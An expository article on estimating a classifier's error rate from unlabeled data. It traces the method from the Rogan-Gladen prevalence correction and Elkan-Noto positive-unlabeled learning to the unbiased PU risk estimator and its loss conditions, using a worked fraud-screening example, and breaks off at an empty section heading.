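# Estimating a Classifier's Test Risk from Unlabeled Data: Positive-Unlabeled Estimators and Their Relatives

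## Risk, unlabeled data and the need for an assumption

Risk estimation from unlabeled data is a group of statistical methods for working out how often a classifier errs on new cases when the true class of most of those cases is unknown. A classifier is a rule that assigns an input, such as a card payment or an X-ray image, to one of a fixed set of classes. The usual way to check one is to collect new inputs, have people label each one with its true class, and count the mistakes. When inputs are plentiful but labels are scarce, these methods replace most of the labels with an assumption about how the classes mix in the data. They go back to a 1978 correction for imperfect medical tests. Between 2014 and 2017, machine learning researchers rebuilt the idea for data with some known positive cases and no known negative ones, and by 2026 it was being used to score language models.

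### Loss, risk and the sample average

A loss is a number that records how bad a prediction is, given the true label. The simplest is the zero-one loss: 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one. Risk is the expected loss over a whole population. For a classifier f, a loss ℓ and a random case with input X and label Y,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

With the zero-one loss, risk is the error rate, the share of the population that f gets wrong.

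Nobody can observe the risk directly, because that would take a label for every member of the population. An evaluator can instead estimate it by labeling n randomly chosen cases and averaging their losses. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021), a widely used textbook, treats this as the ordinary statistical problem of estimating a mean, so the standard terms apply. An estimate is unbiased if it is correct on average over repeated samples. Its variance measures how widely the results from those samples scatter around their own average. It is consistent if it converges to the true risk as the sample grows. An estimate can be unbiased or consistent without being both. The loss on the first labeled case alone is an unbiased estimate, but it doesn't improve as more cases are labeled. The sample average plus 1/n is biased at every sample size but still consistent, because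 1/n shrinks to zero.

For the zero-one loss, the variance of the sample average is R(1 − R)/n, which is largest when the risk is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues calculate that in this worst case, 2,500 labels give a standard deviation of 0.01, and 10,000 labels put roughly 95% of estimates within 0.01 (two standard deviations) of the true risk. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many labels. The 95% figure relies on a normal approximation that is exact only in the limit of infinite n. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds at any sample size, requires about 15,000 labels to keep the chance of overestimating the true risk by 0.01 or more below 5%.

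All of this assumes that the labeled cases come from the test distribution, the population on which the classifier will be used. A sample average from a different population estimates the risk on that population. The textbook describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had blood from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it collected donations from university students. A classifier could separate those two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, and its score would not show how well it could tell sick older men from healthy ones.

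### A fraud screen

Many classifiers have just two classes: a positive class, which is the thing sought, and a negative class, which is everything else. Take an invented screen that flags payments as suspected fraud, with fraud as the positive class. The class prior, written π, is the share of positives in a population. Here π = 0.20, far above the rate in real payment traffic but convenient for arithmetic. The class-conditional distribution of a class is how the inputs of that class alone are distributed: the amounts, hours and devices typical of frauds, say, as against those typical of legitimate payments. The whole population is the two mixed in proportion,

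p(x) = π p₊(x) + (1 − π) p₋(x),

where p₊ and p₋ are the class-conditional distributions of the positives and the negatives.

The true positive rate is the share of positives that a classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags. The screen has a true positive rate of 0.85, so it misses 15% of frauds, and a false positive rate of 0.10. Its risk is the weighted sum of the two kinds of mistake:

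0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11.

On 10,000 payments, leaving sampling noise aside, that comes to 1,100 errors.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Legitimate | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| All payments | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |

The evaluator of this screen cannot fill in most of the table. She has 10,000 unlabeled payments, which give her the bottom row, and a separate list of 400 known frauds, but no payments confirmed as legitimate. If she had labels for 400 randomly chosen payments, the sample average would have a standard deviation of about 0.016; with all 10,000 labeled, it would be about 0.003. Her 400 frauds cannot replace such a sample because they contain only one of the two classes.

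The zero-one loss counts mistakes, but it is nearly useless for training. Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, and a small step usually changes no decisions, so the loss stays flat and gives no direction in which to move. Practitioners therefore minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the error rate. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) recommends the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(z)), where z is the model's score multiplied by the label, coded as +1 or −1. This loss is 0.5 at the decision boundary. For a score of size 2, it is about 0.12 if the answer is right and about 0.88 if it is wrong.

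### Flipping every label

An evaluator with only the unlabeled payments could learn the flag rate, 25%, and with enough data anything else about how the inputs are distributed, but not the risk. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by swapping the classes of cats and dogs while leaving every picture unchanged. Suppose the payments' classes were swapped in the same way, so that every fraud became legitimate and every legitimate payment became a fraud. The screen would still flag the same 2,500 payments. But the 7,200 legitimate payments it passed would now be missed frauds, and the 1,700 frauds it caught would be false alarms, making 8,900 errors and a risk of 0.89. The class prior would be 0.80, and the screen's true and false positive rates would swap. Any calculation on the inputs alone gives the same result in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a risk of 0.11 from one of 0.89, however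 many unlabeled payments the evaluator has.

Other relabelings give the rest of the range, from a risk of 0 if the frauds are exactly the flagged payments to 1 if they are exactly the passed ones. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proved a version of this for a fraud department where a score decides whether the system approves a payment, blocks it or sends it to an analyst, and where labels arrive late. The department sees all inputs and scores, and every label that has come in so far. For any set of current payments that it handles automatically, what it has seen is consistent with all of those actions being right and with all of them being wrong.

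Ruling out the flipped world, implausible as it is, already requires an assumption, for instance that the screen does better than chance, and an assumption that weak leaves many values of the risk possible. The 400 known frauds don't determine the risk either. If half of the 2,000 frauds in the table, chosen at random, were relabeled as legitimate, the payments would be unchanged, the remaining frauds would look the same as before, and the screen would still catch 85% of them. It would now miss 150 of 1,000 frauds and raise 1,650 false alarms, for a risk of 0.18. The risk changes because the class prior has changed, while the flag rate and the true positive rate stay the same.

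Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) gave the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. An evaluator who knows the labeled training population and the distribution of test inputs perfectly can compute an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the test distribution if and only if her assumptions determine the probability of each label given each input there. Building the best possible classifier requires the same probabilities, so measuring a classifier without test labels is in general as hard as building the best one. The same obstacle affects classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved that without test labels, and without an assumption linking the two populations, a rule that must be reliable for every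 class can be forced to return needlessly large sets, however many unlabeled inputs it has.

Every estimate of risk from unlabeled data therefore rests on an assumption that links some labeled data to the test distribution. The fraud evaluator might assume that her 400 known frauds are typical of the frauds in the pool, and also assume a value for π. Deng uses a different link. Analysts audit a random sample of payments, and the department assumes that the present risk exceeds the average risk in the audited sample by at most a fixed rate multiplied by the average age of the audits. The department has to set that rate beforehand, because it cannot learn the rate from changes in the scores. If the rate is too low, the guarantee weakens by the shortfall multiplied by the average age of the audits.

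### Label shift and covariate shift

Two assumptions dominate the study of data that change between training and use. Under label shift, the class priors change while the class-conditional distributions stay the same. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) gives the example of a lung X-ray classifier in use when a pandemic makes pneumonia much more common. This is label shift if infected lungs look the same on X-rays as they did before. Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. In the textbook's example, a model learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then used on cartoons. Zhang and colleagues' rule of thumb is to assume label shift where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift where the input causes the label.

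Either assumption lets us compute the test risk by reweighting the labeled training cases. Under covariate shift, the weight of a case is the density of its input in the test distribution divided by its density in the training distribution. This works only if every input that occurs in the test distribution could also have occurred in training. It fails for the cartoons because a training set of photographs contains no cartoons to reweight. Under label shift, the weight is the share of the case's class in the test distribution divided by its share in training, so a two-class problem needs only two weights, and the test shares can be estimated from unlabeled data. The two corrections generally give different risks, and Garg and colleagues showed that we cannot in general determine which is right from labeled training data and unlabeled test inputs.

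### Why labels are dear

Payment records accumulate automatically, but without fraud labels. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the fraud models of the payment company Ant International. The training data included 24.5 million unlabeled payment histories, but for a digital wallet, one of the three businesses studied, the labeled training data contained 732 confirmed cases of fraud or chargeback (a payment reversed after a dispute). Labels also arrive late. For payments made in April and May 2026, about 66% of the fraud reports had arrived after 30 days, 95% after 95 days and 99% after 135 days. Those percentages count only reports received by late October, so the real delays are if anything longer.

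Some labels never arrive because a payment that the system blocks cannot lead to a chargeback. To measure how much fraud its models caught among small merchants, the company first ran them for eight weeks without letting them intervene. Random audits can also provide these labels, but they take up analyst time that automation was meant to save. In Deng's simulations, sparse auditing delayed when a department could justify automation, while heavy auditing increased the total workload.

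In radiology, specialists' reading time is scarce. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the accuracy of their AI tools with the radiologist's diagnosis. The paper also reports interviews with 16 American and European radiologists, held in spring 2024. They most often monitored AI by going back and manually comparing its output with the written report, which is itself only a proxy for the truth. Their main complaint was a lack of time and staff to do this.

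More recent practice at the Mayo Clinic is better organized but still short of labels. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, report that the clinic runs 17 imaging algorithms of its own more than 10,000 times a week. Staff review the output, but the team uses the final human-corrected outlines to study errors for only three of the algorithms, which outline organs or other structures. For the rest, it relies largely on problem reports from users, counts of runs and technical failures, and checks on scanner settings and patient demographics. These checks trigger an alert when, for example, a new scanner model appears. Such an alert is useful evidence that the inputs have changed, but by the label-flipping argument it doesn't determine the error rate.

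### Judging a classifier and training one

Kiryo and colleagues describe two uses for a risk estimate. Computed on validation data, it can evaluate an existing classifier. Computed on training data, it can serve as the training objective, so that the computer searches for the classifier with the lowest estimated risk. Evaluation normally uses the zero-one loss, which a surrogate loss replaces in training.

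The guarantee that a risk estimate is unbiased holds for a classifier chosen before anyone looks at the data used to score it. Suppose 20 classifiers all have a true risk of 0.11, and we measure each one's error rate on its own random sample of 400 labeled cases. Each estimate is unbiased, but the lowest of the 20 will tend to be near 0.08, about 0.03 below that classifier's true risk. Training makes the same kind of selection among vastly more candidates, and a flexible enough model can memorize its training labels, reaching zero error on them while doing no better than guessing on new cases. With positive and unlabeled data, the estimate can even fall below zero. When Kiryo and colleagues trained a neural network on such data in 2017, the unbiased estimate of its risk kept falling until it was negative, which is impossible for a true error rate, while the error on fresh test data rose.

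## 1978 to 2008: correcting counts and learning from known positives

Medical tests were the first classifiers to have their counts corrected. Epidemiologists wanted to know the prevalence of a disease, the share of a population that has it, but their screening tests missed some sick people and flagged some healthy ones. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, found that the share of positive tests is "a bad estimate" of prevalence and showed how to correct it.

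### Solving for the prior

The fraud screen works like such a test. The payments it flags are partly caught frauds and partly false alarms, so with q for the flagged share, t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate,

q = πt + (1 − π)f.

Moving the terms in π to one side gives q − f = π(t − f), and therefore

π = (q − f) / (t − f).

For the screen, π = (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20, whereas the raw count would have put fraud at 25%. The raw count matches the true share only when missed frauds and false alarms are equal in number, which for this screen happens when 40% of cases are fraud. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, concluded that an uncorrected count can work in principle if the classifier flags the right number of cases on its training data and the class shares have hardly changed since.

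The risk follows from the prior and the two error rates. If the flagged share fell to 17.5% next month, the formula would put fraud at 10% of payments, and the risk would be 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.105, with no new labels needed. This holds only if the screen still catches 85% of frauds and flags 10% of legitimate payments, as it will under label shift. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, traces the correction back at least to 1966 and suggests a check on the assumption. Under label shift, any classifier whose two rates differ should give the same prior. If two classifiers give clearly different priors, the class-conditional distributions have probably changed or the measured rates are inaccurate.

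The denominator t − f is Youden's J, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. At J = 0 the formula breaks down because the test flags the same share of people whatever the prevalence. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the formula still works for a test that does worse than chance, and that it can return impossible values. If the screen flagged only 8% of payments, less than its supposed false positive rate, the estimated share of frauds would be −2.7%. Either the low share flagged is due to sampling chance or the rates do not apply to these payments.

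A small J also magnifies sampling noise. With known rates and n unlabeled cases, the variance of the estimate is q(1 − q)/(nJ²), so for the screen the standard deviation is 0.0058, a third more than that of the raw flagged share. Errors in the rates usually matter more. Edwards and colleagues applied the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave a negative result for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from estimating the test's false positive rate on only 32 people.

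The fraud evaluator is even worse off, because she can estimate the true positive rate from her known frauds but has no way to estimate the false positive rate. Researchers who have labels of both kinds still use the formula, and now also use it to correct the grades that one language model gives another. However, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that a newer estimator has a smaller variance in large samples.

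### Reweighting the probabilities

Many classifiers return a probability and not just a flag, but the Rogan-Gladen formula uses only the flag. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, used the probability. Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) recalled in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning* that the problem came from sorting the pixels of satellite images, covering an area 36 kilometers square, into 11 kinds of land cover, such as forest and road. The mix varied so much from map to map that a classifier trained on one map did not suit the next.

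Suppose a fraud classifier is trained on equal numbers of frauds and legitimate payments. If it gives a payment a 0.6 probability of fraud, that figure is right for a population in which half of all payments are frauds, but too high where fraud is rarer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given an input is proportional to the class's prior times the density of that input within the class. Under label shift, the priors change but the densities within each class do not, so the classifier's output can be corrected by multiplying the probability of each class by its new prior divided by its old one, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

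The new priors are unknown, so Saerens and colleagues estimate them iteratively. They start from the training priors, correct every probability, take the average corrected probability as the new prior, and repeat until the prior stops changing. For example, suppose the classifier gives five new payments fraud probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The first pass uses the old prior of 0.5, which changes nothing, and the average is 0.40. The next pass multiplies the fraud probabilities by 0.40/0.50 = 0.8 and the legitimate ones by 0.60/0.50 = 1.2.

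| Original probability of fraud | Fraud × 0.8 | Legitimate × 1.2 | Corrected probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 0.07 |

The average is now 0.34. Another pass, starting again from the original probabilities, brings it to 0.31, and it settles near 0.26. This is an instance of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a general method for data with missing parts, here the labels. Each pass raises the likelihood, the probability of seeing these inputs if the current prior were true. According to Tasche, Peters and Coberly had studied the same algorithm in 1976. Tasche also proved that it recovers the true prior under label shift if one applies it to the whole population with exact probabilities.

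Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on an artificial data set with equal classes and tested them on samples with other class proportions. Where the true share of one class was 10%, the loop estimated 14.7% and the error-rate correction, which for two classes is the Rogan-Gladen formula, estimated 18.1%. Correcting the probabilities with the loop's estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%; the true prior gave 94.0%. On three medical data sets with a true share of 20%, the loop's estimates ranged from 18.0% to 24.8% and the formula's from 21.5% to 31.3%. The comparison probably put the formula at a disadvantage because its error rates came from the training data. A neural network tends to make fewer mistakes on training data than on new cases, and understated error rates pull the estimate toward one half, as happened here.

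Saerens and colleagues also derived a test of whether the prior has changed, based on how much the new prior raises the likelihood. On the artificial data, it detected every change and raised no false alarm when the mix was still 50:50. However, the test assumes label shift, so a significant result is not evidence that the change is label shift.

The loop depends on the classifier being calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the cases it scores at 0.6 should be positive. Looking back in 2022, Saerens and Decaestecker stressed that many accurate deep learning models are poorly calibrated and need a separate calibration step on held-out labeled data. They also reported that the loop sometimes overcorrects, and that it can get stuck at a prior of 0 or 1 because a class whose prior reaches 0 stays there. Later authors avoided getting stuck by maximizing the likelihood directly. The log-likelihood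 is concave in the priors, so any local maximum is also the global one.

### Known positives and no known negatives

Both corrections start from labeled examples of every class. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, had a database of proteins involved in signaling across cell membranes and wanted to find other proteins that belonged in it. Nobody keeps a list of proteins that do not belong, and they wrote that a biologist asked for examples could only answer "all other proteins."

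They imagined a single pool of cases in which someone has labeled some of the positives and none of the negatives, a one-sample setting. Write s = 1 for a labeled case and y = 1 for a positive one. Their main assumption is that every positive is equally likely to be labeled, whatever its input. The constant c = P(s = 1 | y = 1) is the labeling rate. A case must be positive to be labeled, so

P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) × c.

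An ordinary learning algorithm can estimate the probability that a case is labeled, without any negative labels, by training a classifier, g, to tell labeled cases from unlabeled ones. Dividing g(x) by c, the fraction of positives that are labeled, gives the probability that x is positive. Even without c, g ranks cases in the right order. The method assumes that every positive is equally likely to be labeled, which is false if, for example, customers report large frauds more often than small ones.

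Suppose the evaluator's 400 known frauds came from the same pool as her 10,000 unlabeled payments. The pool then holds 10,400 payments, of which 2,400 are frauds, so c is 400/2,400, or one sixth. Suppose also that there are three kinds of payments: clear ones, with features that only frauds have; mixed ones, which can be fraudulent or legitimate; and ordinary ones, which are always legitimate.

| Kind | Known frauds | Unlabeled frauds | Legitimate | P(fraud) | P(labeled) | Weight as fraud if unlabeled |
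|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 200 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.167 | 1 |
| Mixed | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 7,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is Elkan and Noto's second result. An unlabeled case counts as a positive with weight w and as a negative with weight 1 − w, where

w(x) = [(1 − c)/c] × [g(x)/(1 − g(x))].

For a mixed payment this is 5 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.56. The table gives the same figure, since 1,000 of the 1,800 unlabeled mixed payments are frauds. The weight is below 0.6 because the evaluator has already removed some of the frauds. A learning algorithm can then train on two copies of each unlabeled payment, one marked fraud and one marked legitimate, with these weights. The sum of the weights plus the number of known frauds gives the number of frauds in the pool, and so the class prior.

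### Estimating the labeling rate

All of this requires c, which the evaluator does not know. Elkan and Noto's preferred estimate is the average of g over labeled cases held out from training. They reason that a labeled case is certainly positive, so P(y = 1 | x) = 1 and g(x) = c. This is a mistake because P(y = 1 | x) depends only on the features, and a legitimate payment may have the same features as a known fraud. For any input that both classes share, g(x) is below c.

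In the table, half of the known frauds are clear and half are mixed, so the average of g is (0.167 + 0.10)/2 = 0.133, not 0.167. The evaluator would conclude that her 400 frauds were 13.3% of all frauds, that the pool held 3,000 frauds, and that 26% of her unlabeled payments were fraudulent, when the truth is 20%. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) describes this pattern, in which the method underestimates c where classes overlap and so overestimates the share of positives. According to *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016), the theory behind the estimator covers only classes that share no inputs.

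Elkan and Noto also proposed taking the maximum of g. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains that this only requires some inputs to be certainly positive, as the clear payments are. Elkan and Noto preferred the average because a maximum depends on one case and varies more from sample to sample. The maximum also tends to be too high when g is noisy.

Some certainty of this kind is necessary. Elkan and Noto held that the class prior can be estimated in the one-sample setting but not in the two-sample setting, where the known positives come from a separate collection. But having one sample is not enough by itself. The relabeling that raised the screen's risk from 0.11 to 0.18 would also raise c from one sixth to 0.29, with no visible change in the data. We can rule it out only because we know that clear payments are always frauds.

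The estimate did well in Elkan and Noto's own tests, but those tests suited it. On artificial data with a true c of 0.2, the estimate was 0.193 using only 20 labeled validation cases. The protein data had 2,453 known positives and 4,906 unlabeled records, 348 of which earlier manual work had identified as positive. The estimates of c were within 0.15% of 0.876, the value calculated from the true labels. A classifier trained on the weighted records was 95.7% accurate, compared with 96.0% for one trained on all the true labels and 94.7% for the best earlier method. That earlier method took about 300 times as long to train because it had to search for its settings. However, the classes in the protein test hardly overlapped, and only 7% of the unlabeled records were positive.

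### From weights to risk

Elkan and Noto showed that the weights can also be used to estimate the average of any function of input and label, including a loss. With the zero-one loss, each unlabeled payment that the screen passes adds w to the expected number of errors, and each one that it flags adds 1 − w. Suppose that, among the unlabeled payments, the screen flags all 1,000 clear ones, 1,260 of the 1,800 mixed ones and 240 ordinary ones. With the right weights, the expected errors are 300 among passed mixed payments, 560 among flagged mixed ones and 240 among flagged ordinary ones. The total is 1,100, which gives a risk of 0.11.

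Using the underestimate of c, 0.133, raises the weight of a mixed payment to 0.72 and that of a clear one to 1.3, which is too large to be a probability. Each flagged clear payment then counts as −0.3 errors, and the estimated risk is 0.068. Capping the weights at 1 raises the estimate to 0.098, which is still too low.

Elkan and Noto used the weights to train classifiers and to estimate the prior, not to measure risk. Even with the correct c, errors in g would distort a risk estimate based on the weights. Each weight depends on g(x)/(1 − g(x)), which is nonlinear in g, so errors in g that average to zero do not cancel in the weights. By 2008, researchers could estimate class proportions and correct a classifier's probabilities, but their estimates of its risk from positive and unlabeled cases were only as good as a second model's probability for each case. Without such a model, they had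 no estimate that would be right on average for any fixed classifier.

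## 2014 to 2016: an unbiased risk estimate from positive and unlabeled samples

*Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2014) introduced an unbiased estimate of a classifier's risk. It requires a sample of known positives, a sample of unlabeled cases (together called PU data) and the class prior, but no negatives and no second model. The intended tasks include land-cover mapping, where built-up areas are easy to mark but rural land is too diverse to label, and finding outliers in data that are mostly normal.

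### Solving for the false alarms

The risk of the fraud screen has two parts, missed frauds and false alarms. With t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate,

R = π(1 − t) + (1 − π)f.

The evaluator's known frauds and the class prior give her the first part but not the second. The flagged share q, however, satisfies the equation behind Rogan and Gladen's correction:

q = πt + (1 − π)f.

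Rogan and Gladen solved it for π. Du Plessis and colleagues took π as known and solved for the false alarms:

(1 − π)f = q − πt.

Substituting this into the risk gives

R = π(1 − t) − πt + q.

The evaluator can now estimate everything on the right. The screen passes 60 of her 400 known frauds, flags the other 340, and flags 2,500 of the 10,000 unlabeled payments, so

0.20 × 0.15 − 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.25 = 0.03 − 0.17 + 0.25 = 0.11.

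The last two terms add up to 0.08, the share of all payments that are false alarms. Legitimate payments make up 0.80 of the total, so the false positive rate is 0.08/0.80 = 0.10, which she could not have measured directly.

The same steps work for any loss, as the three researchers showed a year later. Let h(x) be the classifier's score for an input, and let E₊, E₋ and E_U be averages over the positives, the negatives and the whole population. The population is a mixture of the two classes, so the average loss from treating every case as negative is a mixture too:

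E_U[ℓ(h(X), −1)] = π E₊[ℓ(h(X), −1)] + (1 − π) E₋[ℓ(h(X), −1)].

The last term is the negatives' contribution to the risk. Moving it to one side and adding the positives' contribution gives

R(h) = π E₊[ℓ(h(X), +1)] − π E₊[ℓ(h(X), −1)] + E_U[ℓ(h(X), −1)].

The third term adds a loss for every flagged payment, as if the whole pool were legitimate. This wrongly includes the frauds the screen caught. The second term subtracts the loss for those frauds, estimated from the known frauds, and the first term adds the loss for missed frauds.

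Replacing the three averages with sample averages gives the PU risk estimator. Each sample average is unbiased, and the formula only multiplies them by fixed numbers and adds them, so the estimator is unbiased at any sample size for a classifier fixed in advance. It is also consistent as both samples grow.

The estimate requires no description of the negatives, which are whatever remains of the pool after subtracting the positives. It does require the right prior and known frauds that are typical of the frauds in the pool. With a prior of 0.25 instead of 0.20, the evaluator would have calculated a risk of 0.075. The unlabeled sample must also represent the whole population, as it does when the known frauds come from a separate collection. If they come out of the pool itself, too few frauds remain in it and the estimate is biased. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled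 Learning Algorithms* (2025) derives the size of this bias.

Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, had to deal with that last requirement in image generation. To steer an image generator away from unwanted content, such as copyrighted pictures, they needed the probability that a half-finished image belonged to the unwanted kind. They used examples of the unwanted content as positives and the generator's own unfinished images as unlabeled cases. But steering changes the mix of unfinished images, so the images no longer represent what the generator would produce unsteered. Takagi and Sugiyama therefore reweighted them to match the unsteered generator before putting them into the formula.

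### Training against the unlabeled pool

With the zero-one loss, the screen either flags a fraud or misses it, so t is one minus the miss rate. The risk can then be written with the miss rate alone, which is the form du Plessis and colleagues published in 2014:

R = 2π(1 − t) + q − π.

For the screen this is 0.06 + 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.11. The final π is a constant, so it doesn't affect which classifier has the lowest risk. Minimizing the risk is therefore an ordinary weighted classification problem, separating known positives from unlabeled cases, with a weight of 2π on the miss rate among the positives and 1 on the flag rate among the unlabeled cases. Software that accepts a weight for each class, such as libsvm, could already solve it.

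The weight of 2π exactly compensates for training the classifier to pass every unlabeled payment, including the 2,000 that are frauds. Flagging payments with input x lowers the risk when 2πp₊(x) is greater than p(x), or equivalently when πp₊(x)/p(x) is greater than one half. By Bayes' rule, that ratio is the probability that a payment with input x is a fraud, so the trained classifier should flag any payment that is more likely than not to be a fraud.

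In the earlier example, only fraudsters make the clear payments, while the mixed ones may be fraudulent or legitimate. Each of the 400 known frauds has a weight of 0.4/400 = 0.001, and each unlabeled payment has a weight of 0.0001. Passing the mixed payments would miss 200 known frauds and add 0.20 to the estimated risk. Flagging them would flag 1,800 unlabeled payments and add 0.18, so the classifier should flag them. This is correct, since 1,000 of the 1,800 are frauds. Without the weights, the classifier would have compared 200 missed frauds with 1,800 flagged payments and passed all the mixed payments.

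### The symmetric condition

Training needs a surrogate in place of the zero-one loss, and the 2014 formula does not work with every surrogate. The step from the three-term formula to the two-term one used the fact that a fraud is either flagged or missed, so that its losses under the two possible labels add up to 1. Writing z for the score multiplied by the label, a surrogate has to satisfy the symmetric condition

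ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = 1.

With the sigmoid loss, the losses a score would receive under the positive and negative labels always add up to 1. For a score of 2, they are 0.12 and 0.88. The ramp loss has the same property. It equals (1 − z)/2, limited to the range from 0 to 1, where z is the score multiplied by the label (+1 or −1).

The hinge loss, the standard choice for support vector machines (a widely used type of classifier), does not always sum to 1 when its values at z and −z are added. Du Plessis and colleagues defined it as the larger of (1 − z)/2 and 0. Suppose the classifier gives a fraud a score of 3. As a known positive, the fraud has a loss of 0, as it should. But the same kind of fraud is also in the unlabeled pool, where the formula treats it as legitimate, and there the hinge loss is (1 + 3)/2 = 2. The constant at the end of the formula cancels only 1 of this, which leaves a penalty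 of 1 for a correct and confident answer. The ramp loss in the pool would be exactly 1, so the constant would cancel it completely.

The penalty is weighted by π, so it does most harm when positives are common. Du Plessis and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, training classifiers to tell zeros from each of the other nine digits at six priors. With a prior of 0.9, the classifiers trained with the hinge loss misclassified about 9.9% of cases for all nine digits, the same error rate as labeling everything positive. Those trained with the ramp loss misclassified between 1.4% and 8.9%. The hinge loss had the lower error in only five of the 54 comparisons, and never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

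A surrogate that satisfies the symmetric condition makes training harder, however, because every useful symmetric loss is non-convex. Training is easiest when the objective is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. Such an objective has no valleys except the lowest one, so moving downhill leads to the best classifier. If a symmetric loss were convex, it would also have to be concave, since ℓ(z) = 1 − ℓ(−z). Only a straight line is both, and a straight-line loss falls below zero for confident correct answers. For the ramp loss, du Plessis and colleagues used a procedure that solves a series of convex problems and can stop at a classifier that is only locally the best.

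### The linear-odd condition

The same three researchers removed this difficulty in *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015), where the known positives and the unlabeled cases have different loss functions. This is the three-term formula. Each known positive counts with the difference ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z), and each unlabeled case counts with the ordinary loss for a negative. No symmetry is necessary for the estimate to be unbiased. The question is only whether the sum is convex, and it is if the loss itself is convex and satisfies what later papers call the linear-odd condition:

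ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z) = −z.

The risk then simplifies to

R(h) = −π E₊[h(X)] + E_U[ℓ(h(X), −1)].

Training raises the average score of the known frauds while penalizing high scores in the pool. The first term is linear in the scores and the second is convex, so the objective is convex if the score is a weighted sum of the input's features. With the logistic loss, the score that minimizes the objective for a given input corresponds to the correct fraud probability, πp₊(x)/p(x). For a mixed payment, that is 0.10/0.18 = 0.56.

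Kiryo and colleagues sorted the common losses by which of the two conditions they satisfy. The table uses du Plessis and colleagues' scaling of the hinge loss.

| Loss | Value | Symmetric | Linear-odd | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | yes | no | no |
| Ramp | (1 − z)/2, kept between 0 and 1 | yes | no | no |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(z)) | yes | no | no |
| Squared | (z − 1)²/4 | no | yes | yes |
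| Logistic | ln(1 + exp(−z)) | no | yes | yes |
| Double hinge | largest of 0, (1 − z)/2 and −z | no | yes | yes |
| Hinge | larger of 0 and (1 − z)/2 | no | no | yes |

The hinge loss fails both conditions. The difference ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z) gets steeper as z falls below 1, then less steep below −1, and this second bend makes the objective non-convex. The 2015 paper introduced the double hinge loss, which makes the difference a straight line by rising more steeply for badly wrong answers. Classifiers trained with it were as accurate as those trained with the non-convex method and took much less computation.

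Convexity mattered in 2015 because the classifiers had scores that were linear in their parameters. A neural network's score is not, so its objective is non-convex whatever the loss. Kiryo and colleagues preferred the sigmoid loss for networks because its slope is never zero, whereas the ramp loss is flat for scores above 1 or below -1. Recent work often ignores both conditions and uses the three-term formula with a loss chosen for other reasons. Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, wanted to find misstated company accounts, which are rare and can look much like honest ones. They used the focal loss, which gives less weight to cases the classifier already gets right, in a version of the formula that cannot go below zero. They report state-of-the-art results on 14 public data sets with few positives. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026)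 applies the same formula to language models that learn a user's preferences, where there are examples of what the user likes but no representative sample of what they dislike.

### How precise the estimate is

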